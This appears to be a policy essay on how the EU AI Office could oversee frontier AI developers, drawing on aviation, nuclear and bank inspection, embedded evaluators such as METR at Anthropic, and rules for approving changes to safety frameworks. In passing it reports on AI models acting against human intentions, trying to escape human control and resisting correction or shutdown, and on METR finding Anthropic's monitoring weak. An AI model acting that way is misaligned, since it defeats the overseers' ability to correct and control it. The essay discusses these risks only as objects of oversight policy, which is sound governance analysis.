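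AI providers also do their own testing, but the AI Office has less control over the people involved than the FAA has at Boeing. The FAA approves the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and it can remove them or take back the work it delegated. The people who write a Model Report act only for the company, and the AI Office does not choose them and cannot dismiss them. The Code also requires many signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, but the company selects them. The AI Office therefore has even more reason than the FAA to repeat some of the tests itself.

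### Contracts for outside testing

The AI Office has hired outside organisations to help with its work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Four lots match the four risks that the Code requires developers to address, and a fifth covers wider risks to society. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the lots on weapons and loss of control at €1.8 million each and the one on cyberattacks at €2 million.

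FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the group that won the lot on weapons. It will supply threat models (descriptions of how an attacker might use AI), benchmarks for the most worrying scenarios and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The other members include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, which is developing the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio had previously won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so some of the same specialists now work for both the EU and the US government.

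Contractors can supply skills that the AI Office would need years to build. But as with the 737 MAX, an authority that delegates work also delegates the judgement unless its own staff can question the results. If a contractor reports that a model gives little help with viruses, someone at the Office has to be able to judge whether the test was hard enough and whether the testers tried everything a determined attacker would.

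### How the Commission appoints independent experts

Article 4 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 provides several ways to find independent experts for a model evaluation. The Commission can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list of suitable ones, then choose from the list later without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which may be quickest in an emergency, or use an ordinary public procurement procedure.

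Article 3, on independence, requires the Commission to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. The Commission must also consider contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. The expert makes a declaration of interest and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

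Contracts with a developer's competitors are also relevant to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator paid by Anthropic might go easy on Anthropic, but might also have a reason to be hard on OpenAI.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has adequate security procedures or access to them. This requirement is hard for a small research group to meet, because the group may receive access to model weights that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties continues after their work ends.

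A provider can object to an expert by sending the Commission "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. (The clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the article, though its meaning is clear.) This high standard makes it harder for a provider to dispute the choice of expert instead of responding to the results. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to keep information secure or whose changed circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence.

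The AI Act requires experts to be independent, to have the right expertise and to be able to work objectively. A provider might argue that SaferAI is not objective because it helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its enforcement powers "with confidence and resolve". That objection would probably fail, because wanting the law enforced does not prove bias against a particular company.

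### Can an evaluator work for both sides?

The regulation obliges the Commission to take experts' contracts with developers into account, but does not ban experts who have worked for them. The Commission can therefore treat a researcher who gave one paid talk at Google ten months ago differently from a firm that gets half its income from OpenAI. But the AI Act itself requires independence from any provider, so the Commission could hardly appoint the firm.

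Many realistic cases lie between these two. OpenAI's reports on its ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both from the summer of 2025, describe tests by SecureBio. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model today, it would have to ask whether that work was done under contract, when it ended and whether SecureBio had done any more for OpenAI since. A contract that ended in August 2025 would fall outside the minimum period, although the Commission may look back further.

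A strict approach would exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because they learned it by working with developers, and some evaluation groups now have staff inside the companies. Lawfare warned that the pool of qualified evaluators was even smaller than the AI Office's own team for the most capable models. A lenient approach would repeat part of the problem at Boeing, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if nobody there applies pressure.

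The Commission could ease the problem by separating the tasks. An organisation with developers among its clients could design a test for biological risks, and other scientists could check it for weaknesses before anyone used it. People without such clients could then run the test on a particular company's model and interpret the results. They would still need enough skill to notice when a test has gone wrong, and the AI Office's own staff would be the most dependable source of such people.

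## Inspectors assigned to one company

The FAA assigns named inspectors to oversee each airline, and some stay with the same company for years. US nuclear and banking regulators station inspectors inside the companies. The AI Office does neither. In late 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators they had chosen work inside the companies, and Hungary proposed that the EU send its own teams.

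### The FAA's principal inspectors

Three FAA inspectors share the main responsibility for overseeing an airline. The principal operations inspector covers flying, including crew training and cockpit procedures. The principal maintenance inspector covers airframe and engine upkeep, and the principal avionics inspector covers electronics such as radios and navigation equipment.

For a large airline, the three work in a certificate management office that usually oversees only that airline. They have assistants, specialists in each aircraft type, cabin safety inspectors and data analysts. FAA inspectors in other cities check the airline's aircraft and contractors there and report what they find. A small charter company gets much less attention because its inspectors also oversee many other companies.

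The principal inspectors settle most everyday questions themselves. If an airline wants to change how it trains captains, the operations inspector reviews the new programme and approves or rejects it. If it wants longer intervals between certain engine checks, it has to convince the maintenance inspector. The principals also sign the airline's operations specifications, which list the kinds of flying it may do, and plan the surveillance of the airline.

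Only FAA headquarters can exempt an airline from a regulation, and the agency's lawyers handle fines. A principal inspector also can't waive an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type because of a known defect. An airline that wants to deal with the defect another way needs the agreement of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft's design.

### Regulators with a desk on site

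FAA principal inspectors work in government offices and visit the airline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, normally at least two per site. The plant provides their office rent-free and must give them the same immediate access as its regular employees. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

A resident inspector learns things about a plant that a team visiting for a week mostly misses. The inspector can sit in on the morning meeting where staff review the night's problems, then go and look at a pump mentioned there. After a year or two, the inspector knows which repairs the managers keep postponing and which engineer answers questions candidly.

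The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also keep permanent teams of resident examiners for the largest US banks. Even a large team can miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by a unit in London. The bank had about 110 resident examiners at the time, according to the New York Times, but none in that unit's offices.

Resident inspectors can also start to see things the company's way. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He described a culture of deference to the banks. One person he interviewed recalled that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

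Regulators try to limit this. A resident nuclear inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. A senior bank examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for the bank he or she supervised.

### Southwest Airlines, 2008

In the FAA's best-known case of an inspector who grew too close to a company, the inspector had no desk at the company. In 1988, fatigue cracks tore away part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. In 2004, the FAA ordered airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s repeatedly for such cracks.

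In March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed these checks on 46 aircraft, which had made 59,791 flights since the previous June, and told its principal maintenance inspector. The aircraft should have stayed on the ground until someone had examined them, but the inspector let Southwest keep flying them while it completed the checks. They made another 1,451 flights in just over a week. Six had cracks. The Transportation Department's Inspector General estimated that the aircraft had carried 6 million passengers while the checks were overdue.

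The inspector treated the case as a voluntary disclosure. To encourage reporting, the FAA normally doesn't fine an airline that reports its own violation, but the airline must first have stopped the violation. Southwest had not, and the inspector accepted its report anyway. Southwest's regulatory compliance manager was a former FAA inspector who had once worked under the inspector handling the case.

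Two of his colleagues, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress. Boutris had been raising concerns about Southwest's handling of airworthiness directives since 2003. According to the Inspector General, an internal FAA review concluded in April 2007 that the principal inspector was complicit, yet the agency did not begin enforcement until November. The Inspector General also found that the office had not carried out 21 key inspections of Southwest for at least five years. In March 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and it settled a year later for $7.5 million.

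Since 2011, an FAA rule has barred airlines from hiring a former inspector to represent them before the agency if, in the previous two years, that person directly oversaw the airline or supervised someone who did. Former inspectors may still take jobs at the airline that don't involve dealing with the FAA. The FAA also bars newly hired inspectors from overseeing their former employers for two years.

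The Inspector General also wanted the FAA to rotate its supervisory inspectors. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2008 that would have limited them to five years with the same airline, but the limit never became law. One drawback of rotation is that a new principal inspector needs time to learn how a large airline works.

Rotating inspectors might not have exposed the Southwest case any sooner. Two people in the same office exposed it because they knew the airline as well as their superior did and could see what he was allowing. A single resident inspector at a company would have no colleague who knew it well enough to notice such a problem.

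### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models.

The terms are generous by industry standards. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). They can test the finished model and watch how Anthropic trains it and how its safeguards work in practice. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

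Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, so a leak could do a lot of damage, and because the details seldom matter for judging risk. Anthropic can make exceptions. The six work under an enforceable contract and may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

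METR can publish its analyses without Anthropic's approval. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to tell readers how much access it had.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which also works for the AI Office, reviewed the section on chemical and biological risks in an earlier Anthropic report. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. But Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review.

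The access has already changed what METR believes. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the danger of its models acting against people's intentions. METR had agreed to the review under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough and had little to do with the safeguards. METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's report, with real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to judge the monitoring weaker than it would have from the public text.

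### What Anthropic removed

A second project showed how much a company can hold back from readers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, with a wide margin of error.

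Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. It could remove anything non-public from METR's report, which was a broader right than it had described in October. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

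METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that depended entirely on the company's goodwill might have left out the second point.

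*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) questions whether evaluators can "verify" much yet. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An evaluator inside an AI company has to rely largely on judgement, whereas a bank's auditor can check its accounts against accounting rules. Cotra worries that nobody can develop standards from evaluators' judgements if the reasons for them stay hidden.

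An official could partly solve this problem. Anthropic's redactions limit what METR can tell the public, but they don't bind the Commission, which could request the missing evidence under Article 91 if it needed the evidence to assess compliance. Commission officials have a legal duty to protect business secrets. The public would still see no more than before, but at least one official with no contract with Anthropic could check METR's reasoning.

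### OpenAI's four assessors

After Amodei's promise in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test advanced models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

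Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and the questions they will investigate, and noted that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hopes the agreements are a first step towards employee-level access.

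A team that OpenAI has invited to study one type of misbehaviour works within an agreed scope, so it may do the study very well and never hear about a problem on a neighbouring team. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector can follow a missing repair record into the training department or the stores, because the inspector's remit covers the whole airline.

### Invited guests and appointed inspectors

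| | FAA principal inspectors | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The FAA | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with their agreement |
| Who can end the arrangement | The FAA | The commission | The parties, within their contract | The parties, within their contracts |
| What they see | Whatever is relevant to the airline's operations | The plant, with the access of a regular employee | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team sees | What the agreed scope covers |
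| What they may publish | Little; the agency announces major penalties | Regular inspection reports, through the commission | Their own analyses, after any required redactions | Their own findings, after redactions and possible delays |
| What they can order | They can refuse approvals; fines and exemptions go higher | Little themselves; the commission can shut the plant down | Nothing | Nothing |

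The invited evaluators are better than the officials at making their assessments public. Anyone can read METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, but an airline passenger can't read what the principal inspector thinks of the carrier's safety managers. The evaluators are much weaker than the officials on most of the other points.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit.

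He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of his objection by letting METR publish without approval. METR's reviews have also been more critical than a captured evaluator's would be. But his main point still holds, because if METR found something alarming and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish the finding but could not make Anthropic act on it. The closeness he describes is hard to avoid in a small field, and it would affect officials too, since the AI Office would probably recruit its resident inspectors from the same circles.

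### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026 Hungary circulated a discussion paper that proposed an EU Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST. Its experts would join developers while they built and tested their most advanced models, and would assess the risks. If the experts judged a model dangerous, they could slow or stop its development, as Bede (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444.

That last power goes well beyond what inspectors have in the other fields. A nuclear resident who sees something dangerous calls the regional office, where officials decide whether to order a shutdown. There are good reasons to keep inspection separate from that decision. Engineers will choose their words carefully around a resident who can halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of euros, and a resident who has become friendly with them is the wrong person to decide alone.

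The proposal has no clear basis in current law. Article 92 allows evaluations of a model but doesn't provide for a permanent team at the company. Stopping a model before release would be even harder to justify, given the dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The EU would need new legislation, and a discussion paper from one government doesn't start that process. The Commission would have to propose the law, and the member states and the European Parliament would have to pass it.

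The idea came at a favourable time. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Amodei's own November outline for legislation included evaluators inside the developers.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, used that outline to make his case when EU telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. He told reporters on his way in that voluntary promises by companies were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives. He wanted the EU to move past studies and ministerial statements to concrete measures, and to seek an international agreement. He was speaking only for his own government.

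Martino Lena agrees that access is necessary, but argues that even with more experts on site, a team inside a developer would still judge it largely by the developer's own definitions of what is safe and when testing is complete.

### What a resident official would need

Above all, a resident EU inspector would need a legal right to be on site, which the company could not withdraw after a critical report. The right would have to cover access to people and meetings as well as computer systems. An engineer's hesitation at a release meeting may never be written down, in which case the AI Office could not find out about it by requesting documents.

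The resident would also need someone to report to. METR can publish its findings, but publication is slow and Anthropic's lawyers read the text first. A resident official could call a colleague in Brussels the same afternoon, and the AI Office could then send a formal request or open an evaluation. The law would have to let residents pass on anything relevant to compliance, including material too sensitive to publish.

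The Southwest case also suggests that resident inspectors should work at least in pairs, serve for a limited term, and be able to raise concerns above their own supervisor. They should not be free to join the company they have just supervised. That last rule would make recruitment harder for the AI Office, because a researcher may not accept a public salary without the prospect of a well-paid job at a developer later.

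### Trade secrets, borders and people

Companies would object that residents could leak their most valuable knowledge. That worry is reasonable, particularly if member states lent experts to the team and some later worked for a European competitor. Anthropic's terms with METR show how to reduce the risk. A resident could work only on the company's machines and receive details of the model's architecture only when a specific question required them. Anthropic makes the final decision on exceptions to its terms with METR, but a regulator should not give a company that power.

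Location is a harder problem. Most of the people worth watching work in California, where EU officials have no power to enter a building and would need US visas to take up a post. The EU could still make accepting resident inspectors a condition of selling in Europe. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration inspects medicine factories abroad, including in Europe, and can keep a factory's products out of the country if the owner refuses inspection. The US government might reject the comparison because a leading AI company is a strategic asset in a way that a medicine factory is not. A developer might also respond by releasing its best models in Europe later or not at all.

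The AI Office would also struggle to find enough inspectors. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported that Virkkunen told interviewers in October that some models had become so powerful that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that proper testing took highly skilled specialists and enough time. Six resident inspectors at each of ten providers would come to 60 people, more than the whole AI Safety unit. Two at each of the four or five leading developers would come to eight to ten. The AI Office could plausibly fill those posts with its planned recruits, but only by giving up some of the specialists it needs in Brussels to read the other providers' submissions.

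## Approving changes before they take effect

An EU airline needs its authority's approval before appointing a new accountable manager. A company that has signed the Code of Practice can raise the risk threshold at which its strictest safeguards apply and start using it at once. It then has up to five business days to give the AI Office the revised Framework.

### Which changes an airline must clear first

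The EU rule on changes is ORO.GEN.130, which the UK kept almost word for word when it left the EU. According to the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, an airline needs prior approval for any change that affects the scope of its air operator certificate (AOC), its operations specifications, or two parts of its management system: the safety policy and the lines of responsibility, including those of the accountable manager. EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation* would update a legal reference in the rule but not change this list.

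Other aviation rules add specific items that need prior approval. The UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.GEN.130(b) Changes related to an AOC holder* lists many of them, such as leasing agreements, pilots' training programmes and the minimum equipment list, which states which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs.

The airline only has to notify the authority of other changes, but it must follow a procedure the authority has approved. EASA's *FAQ n.19140* explains that the two can agree on a more specific list of changes that don't need approval when the airline first gets its certificate. The airline can't later rewrite the procedure on its own. If it could, it could exempt an awkward change from approval.

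UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes* requires the authority to verify that an airline will still comply before approving a change, and to set the conditions under which the airline may fly in the meantime. If an airline goes ahead without a required approval, the authority must suspend, limit or revoke its certificate. The authority also checks changes that only require notification, and can ask for corrections.

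### Three changes at the Dublin airline

Suppose the regional-jet airline in Dublin wants a new accountable manager, a base in Porto and a small correction to its operations manual.

A new accountable manager needs the authority's approval, because this person answers for the whole management system. The authority will want to know, for example, whether the candidate has enough control over the budget to pay for safety work. A new safety manager, who runs the system from day to day, normally needs no approval. EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2019/019/R* (2019) specifies only 20 days' notice. If somebody resigns suddenly, the airline should tell the authority as soon as it can, according to UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*.

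The Porto base is harder to classify. EASA's guidance lists additional locations among the changes that may affect the certificate or the management system, so whether the airline needs approval depends on what it does there. If Porto gets its own manager with responsibility for safety, the lines of responsibility change and the airline needs approval. If two aircraft only spend the night there and their crews still report to Dublin, the authority may have agreed that a notification is enough.

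The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs approval. An operator that corrects a telephone number in its manual only has to notify the aviation authority, but it needs approval to change even one line of the minimum equipment list.

In aviation, organisations usually notify the authority before they make a change. Greece's authority, the Hellenic CAA, asks them to submit notified changes at least 30 days before the changes take effect, according to its *Changes Application Form*. An airline may make an urgent safety change immediately, provided it has applied for any approval the change requires.

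An airline does not need approval every time it loosens a safety margin. If the airline wanted to raise its own tailwind limit at the mountain airport, it would probably only have to notify the authority, as long as the new limit stayed within what the aircraft's manufacturer allows. The same is true of many changes to how it scores risks. The authority would still see the new limit before any pilot used it, and could object.

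### How a signatory changes its Framework

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a signatory to keep its Framework up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". It must assess the Framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. Reasons include a serious incident, a near miss, a new way of developing models, and a safeguard that has become less effective.

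In the assessment, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, looking 12 months ahead. It also records every departure from the Framework, with the reasons, and plans how to prevent more. If the company then revises the Framework, it adds a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and a date.

Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets access to the revised Framework within five business days after it is "confirmed". The Code's glossary, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures, which here are the company's own. The Code does not require the company to send the assessment, so the AI Office would have to ask for the list of departures.

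The Code also requires at least two weeks between confirming a Framework and releasing a model. That rule appears in the measure on creating a Framework but not in the measure on updating one. A company could therefore argue that it may loosen a threshold on Monday and, on Wednesday, release a model that meets only the looser threshold.

The requirement to stay at the state of the art gives the AI Office grounds to object. If other leading developers still apply the stricter threshold, the company would have to explain why its looser threshold is as good. But the AI Office would be objecting after the company had started using the looser threshold.

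### How a signatory changes a model

For changes to models, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The Code's examples include further post-training (training after a model has acquired its general knowledge), new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results.

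If the company makes the change deliberately, it must identify and analyse the risks again, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards if they are not, and update the report, all before customers get the new version. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still holds. This rule is stricter than the one for Frameworks, but the company enforces it on itself, because it decides whether a change is material and whether the new version passes.

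The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of the company confirming it, and the new version of the model may already be on sale by then. Here too, the company can send an interim report first.

### Models that are similar to safer ones

The Code gives lighter treatment to models it calls "similarly safe or safer" because they add little risk to what a company has already assessed. A developer that makes a small, cheap version of its best model for phones shouldn't have to repeat months of testing to show that the small one is no more dangerous.

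To use the exemption, the company first needs a safe reference model. That model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

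The company then compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. For the new model to qualify, the company must not expect it to create a materially different way for harm to occur. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, though the company may disregard small increases that add no material risk. Finally, the company must know of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

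A qualifying model needs no tests by independent external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates of its Model Report. The company must still explain in the report why the model qualifies, and update the report after any material change. If the reference model later turns out to be less safe than the company thought, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

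The exemption is sensible, but it depends on the AI Office having received the reference model's report, not on anyone there having read it. The Code also does not expressly stop a company from using each new model as the reference for the next, so ten steps that each look negligible could produce a model well beyond the one that outsiders last tested. The company is supposed to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and the AI Office could check for this by comparing the newest model with the oldest reference in the chain.

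### Three changes at an AI company

Suppose a signatory has a model on the EU market and plans three changes. It wants to train the model further to find more security holes in software, and to give it a tool for operating a customer's computer. It also wants to raise its threshold for biological weapons, so that its strictest safeguards apply only when a model can help a trained biologist. Those safeguards currently apply once a model can help an amateur.

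| Change | What the company must do first | When the AI Office must get the documents |
|---|---|---|
| More post-training | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report, if the change is material | Within five business days of the company confirming the update, or later with an interim report |
| New tool | The same | The same |
| Looser threshold | Approve the new Framework internally and write a changelog | Within five business days of the company confirming the Framework |

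None of the three requires the AI Office's consent at any point. If the Office had serious concerns, it could use its separate powers to restrict a model, but only if it learned of the change in time.

The AI Office is most likely to have some warning of the extra training. A Model Report must outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, so an attentive reader at the Office might notice the planned change and request the test results before release. The report could also mention the tool, but if a customer builds it, the signatory may learn of it only when people are already using it. The signatory then has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report.

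The Code does not require advance notice of the looser threshold, the change that most resembles an airline rewriting its safety policy. The Framework's estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far may hint that such a change is coming. If that date is three months away, the AI Office could ask now whether the company plans to change the tier.

### How companies have revised their own policies

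Developers have changed their published safety policies several times since the beginning of 2025, in both directions.

In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under the framework, and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

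On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that its security standard for dangerous models no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

The Code came out that July and requires signatories to address harmful manipulation and insider threats. A signatory can drop either from its public policy, but not from the Framework it gives the AI Office, which can be a separate document. Anthropic, for example, has published a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law.

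Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of ability until it had the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It committed instead to a public roadmap of safety goals and to regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

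Google DeepMind's September 2025 update to its Frontier Safety Framework mostly made it stricter. The update added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covered models that might resist correction or shutdown in more detail, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

There is no public record of the AI Office objecting to any of these revisions, and it could not have enforced an objection before August 2026. An aviation authority would most clearly have insisted on approving Anthropic's February change beforehand, because that change rewrote the company's basic safety promise. It would also have wanted to approve some of Google DeepMind's improvements, because ORO.GEN.130 makes no exception for changes that an airline considers improvements.

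### Reasons to require approval

A company is most tempted to loosen a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it. By then it has spent heavily on the model, and its competitors may be close to releasing theirs. The new threshold may still be better than the old one, since companies learn from testing. But someone without a stake in the release should hear the company's reasons before the change takes effect.

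Some changes are also impossible to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas an airline that finds a new procedure dangerous can return to the old one the next day. Even a model that stays on the developer's servers can do harm within hours.

Approval has some support from frontier developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should regulate frontier AI on the model of the FAA, with required technical tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic concludes in its summary of the accompanying proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient". The company had loosened its own policy four months earlier. The two positions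 are more consistent than they seem, because a rule that binds every developer removes the fear of being the only one to stop.

### Queues, staff and urgent fixes

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he warned that a backlog of models would build up awaiting tests and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits.

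Queues are a serious problem for changes in particular, because a developer may release a new model every few months but adjust the ones already on sale far more often. Suppose that ten providers each make one material change a month and that reviewing a change takes ten working days. Reviews would then take 1,200 working days a year, or about ten full-time reviewers if each has 125 days available, and the 38 people in the AI Safety unit also have other work.

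The reviewers would also need a standard to measure changes against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal for US rules worked out the legal structure, especially the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models. An approval rule in the EU would have the same gap. An aviation inspector can compare a revised fuel policy with a detailed regulation, whereas the AI Office would often have only the company's own criteria and those of its competitors.

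The objection that approval would delay safety fixes is easier to answer. If a developer discovers that a phrase makes its model explain how to produce nerve gas, it should block the phrase the same day. Airlines can already apply urgent safety changes before approval, and the AI Office could let developers do the same. It would need to check afterwards that the update contained nothing else and that the fix had not made the model worse in other ways.

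Companies might also stop improving their Frameworks if every improvement required weeks of correspondence with the AI Office. The Office could ask to approve only changes that loosen a commitment, but those are often hard to identify. Anthropic's February revision, for example, dropped an important promise but also added new, regular public reports.

### A waiting period before internal use

Amodei also argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios reported. A power to block only releases would not cover what a company does with a model before selling it. One option is to make companies wait a fixed period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

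Under the Code, most of the work has to be finished by the time a model goes on sale, when the company's own researchers may have been using it for months. The wait would begin earlier, before the model could speed up the development of its successor. Its 60 days would include just over 40 business days. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so evaluators could run their tests, find a flaw in them and start again.

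The two-month wait would apply only to models much stronger than the existing ones, which few small companies build, and it would set back the leading company most. A small developer that did build such a model would find it harder than a large one to pay for lawyers and evaluators and to absorb the delay.

The practical difficulties are more serious. A regulator would have to define "much stronger". Developers can also use a model for research while they are still training it. A company could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several modest ones, and only someone with access to its internal systems could tell. In the EU, such a wait would be hard to impose without new legislation because there is a dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

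### Approving the procedure

Aviation authorities avoid reviewing every change by approving an airline's procedure for managing changes and letting the airline handle most of them itself. Similarly, EASA lets approved aircraft design companies classify their own changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones, while major changes generally go to the agency.

The Code already requires every Framework to describe how the company will update it and who confirms the new version. The AI Office could ask companies to extend that description to cover changes to their models, and then approve the description once.

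Under a reasonable procedure, a company would need the AI Office's approval for only a few changes: raising a risk threshold, dropping a category of risk, removing a safeguard that a Model Report relies on, or changing who can authorise a release. It would notify the Office, perhaps two weeks ahead, of new tools and of training that noticeably increased a dangerous ability. It would log all other changes. The company could make urgent fixes immediately, as long as it told the Office the same day. As in aviation, it would need approval to change the procedure itself.

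If ten providers each submitted two changes a year for approval, the AI Office would have 20 to decide. Even if each decision took one person a month, the office would need only a few people for the work. It would have to set itself a deadline, since a company with a finished model can't wait indefinitely for an answer.

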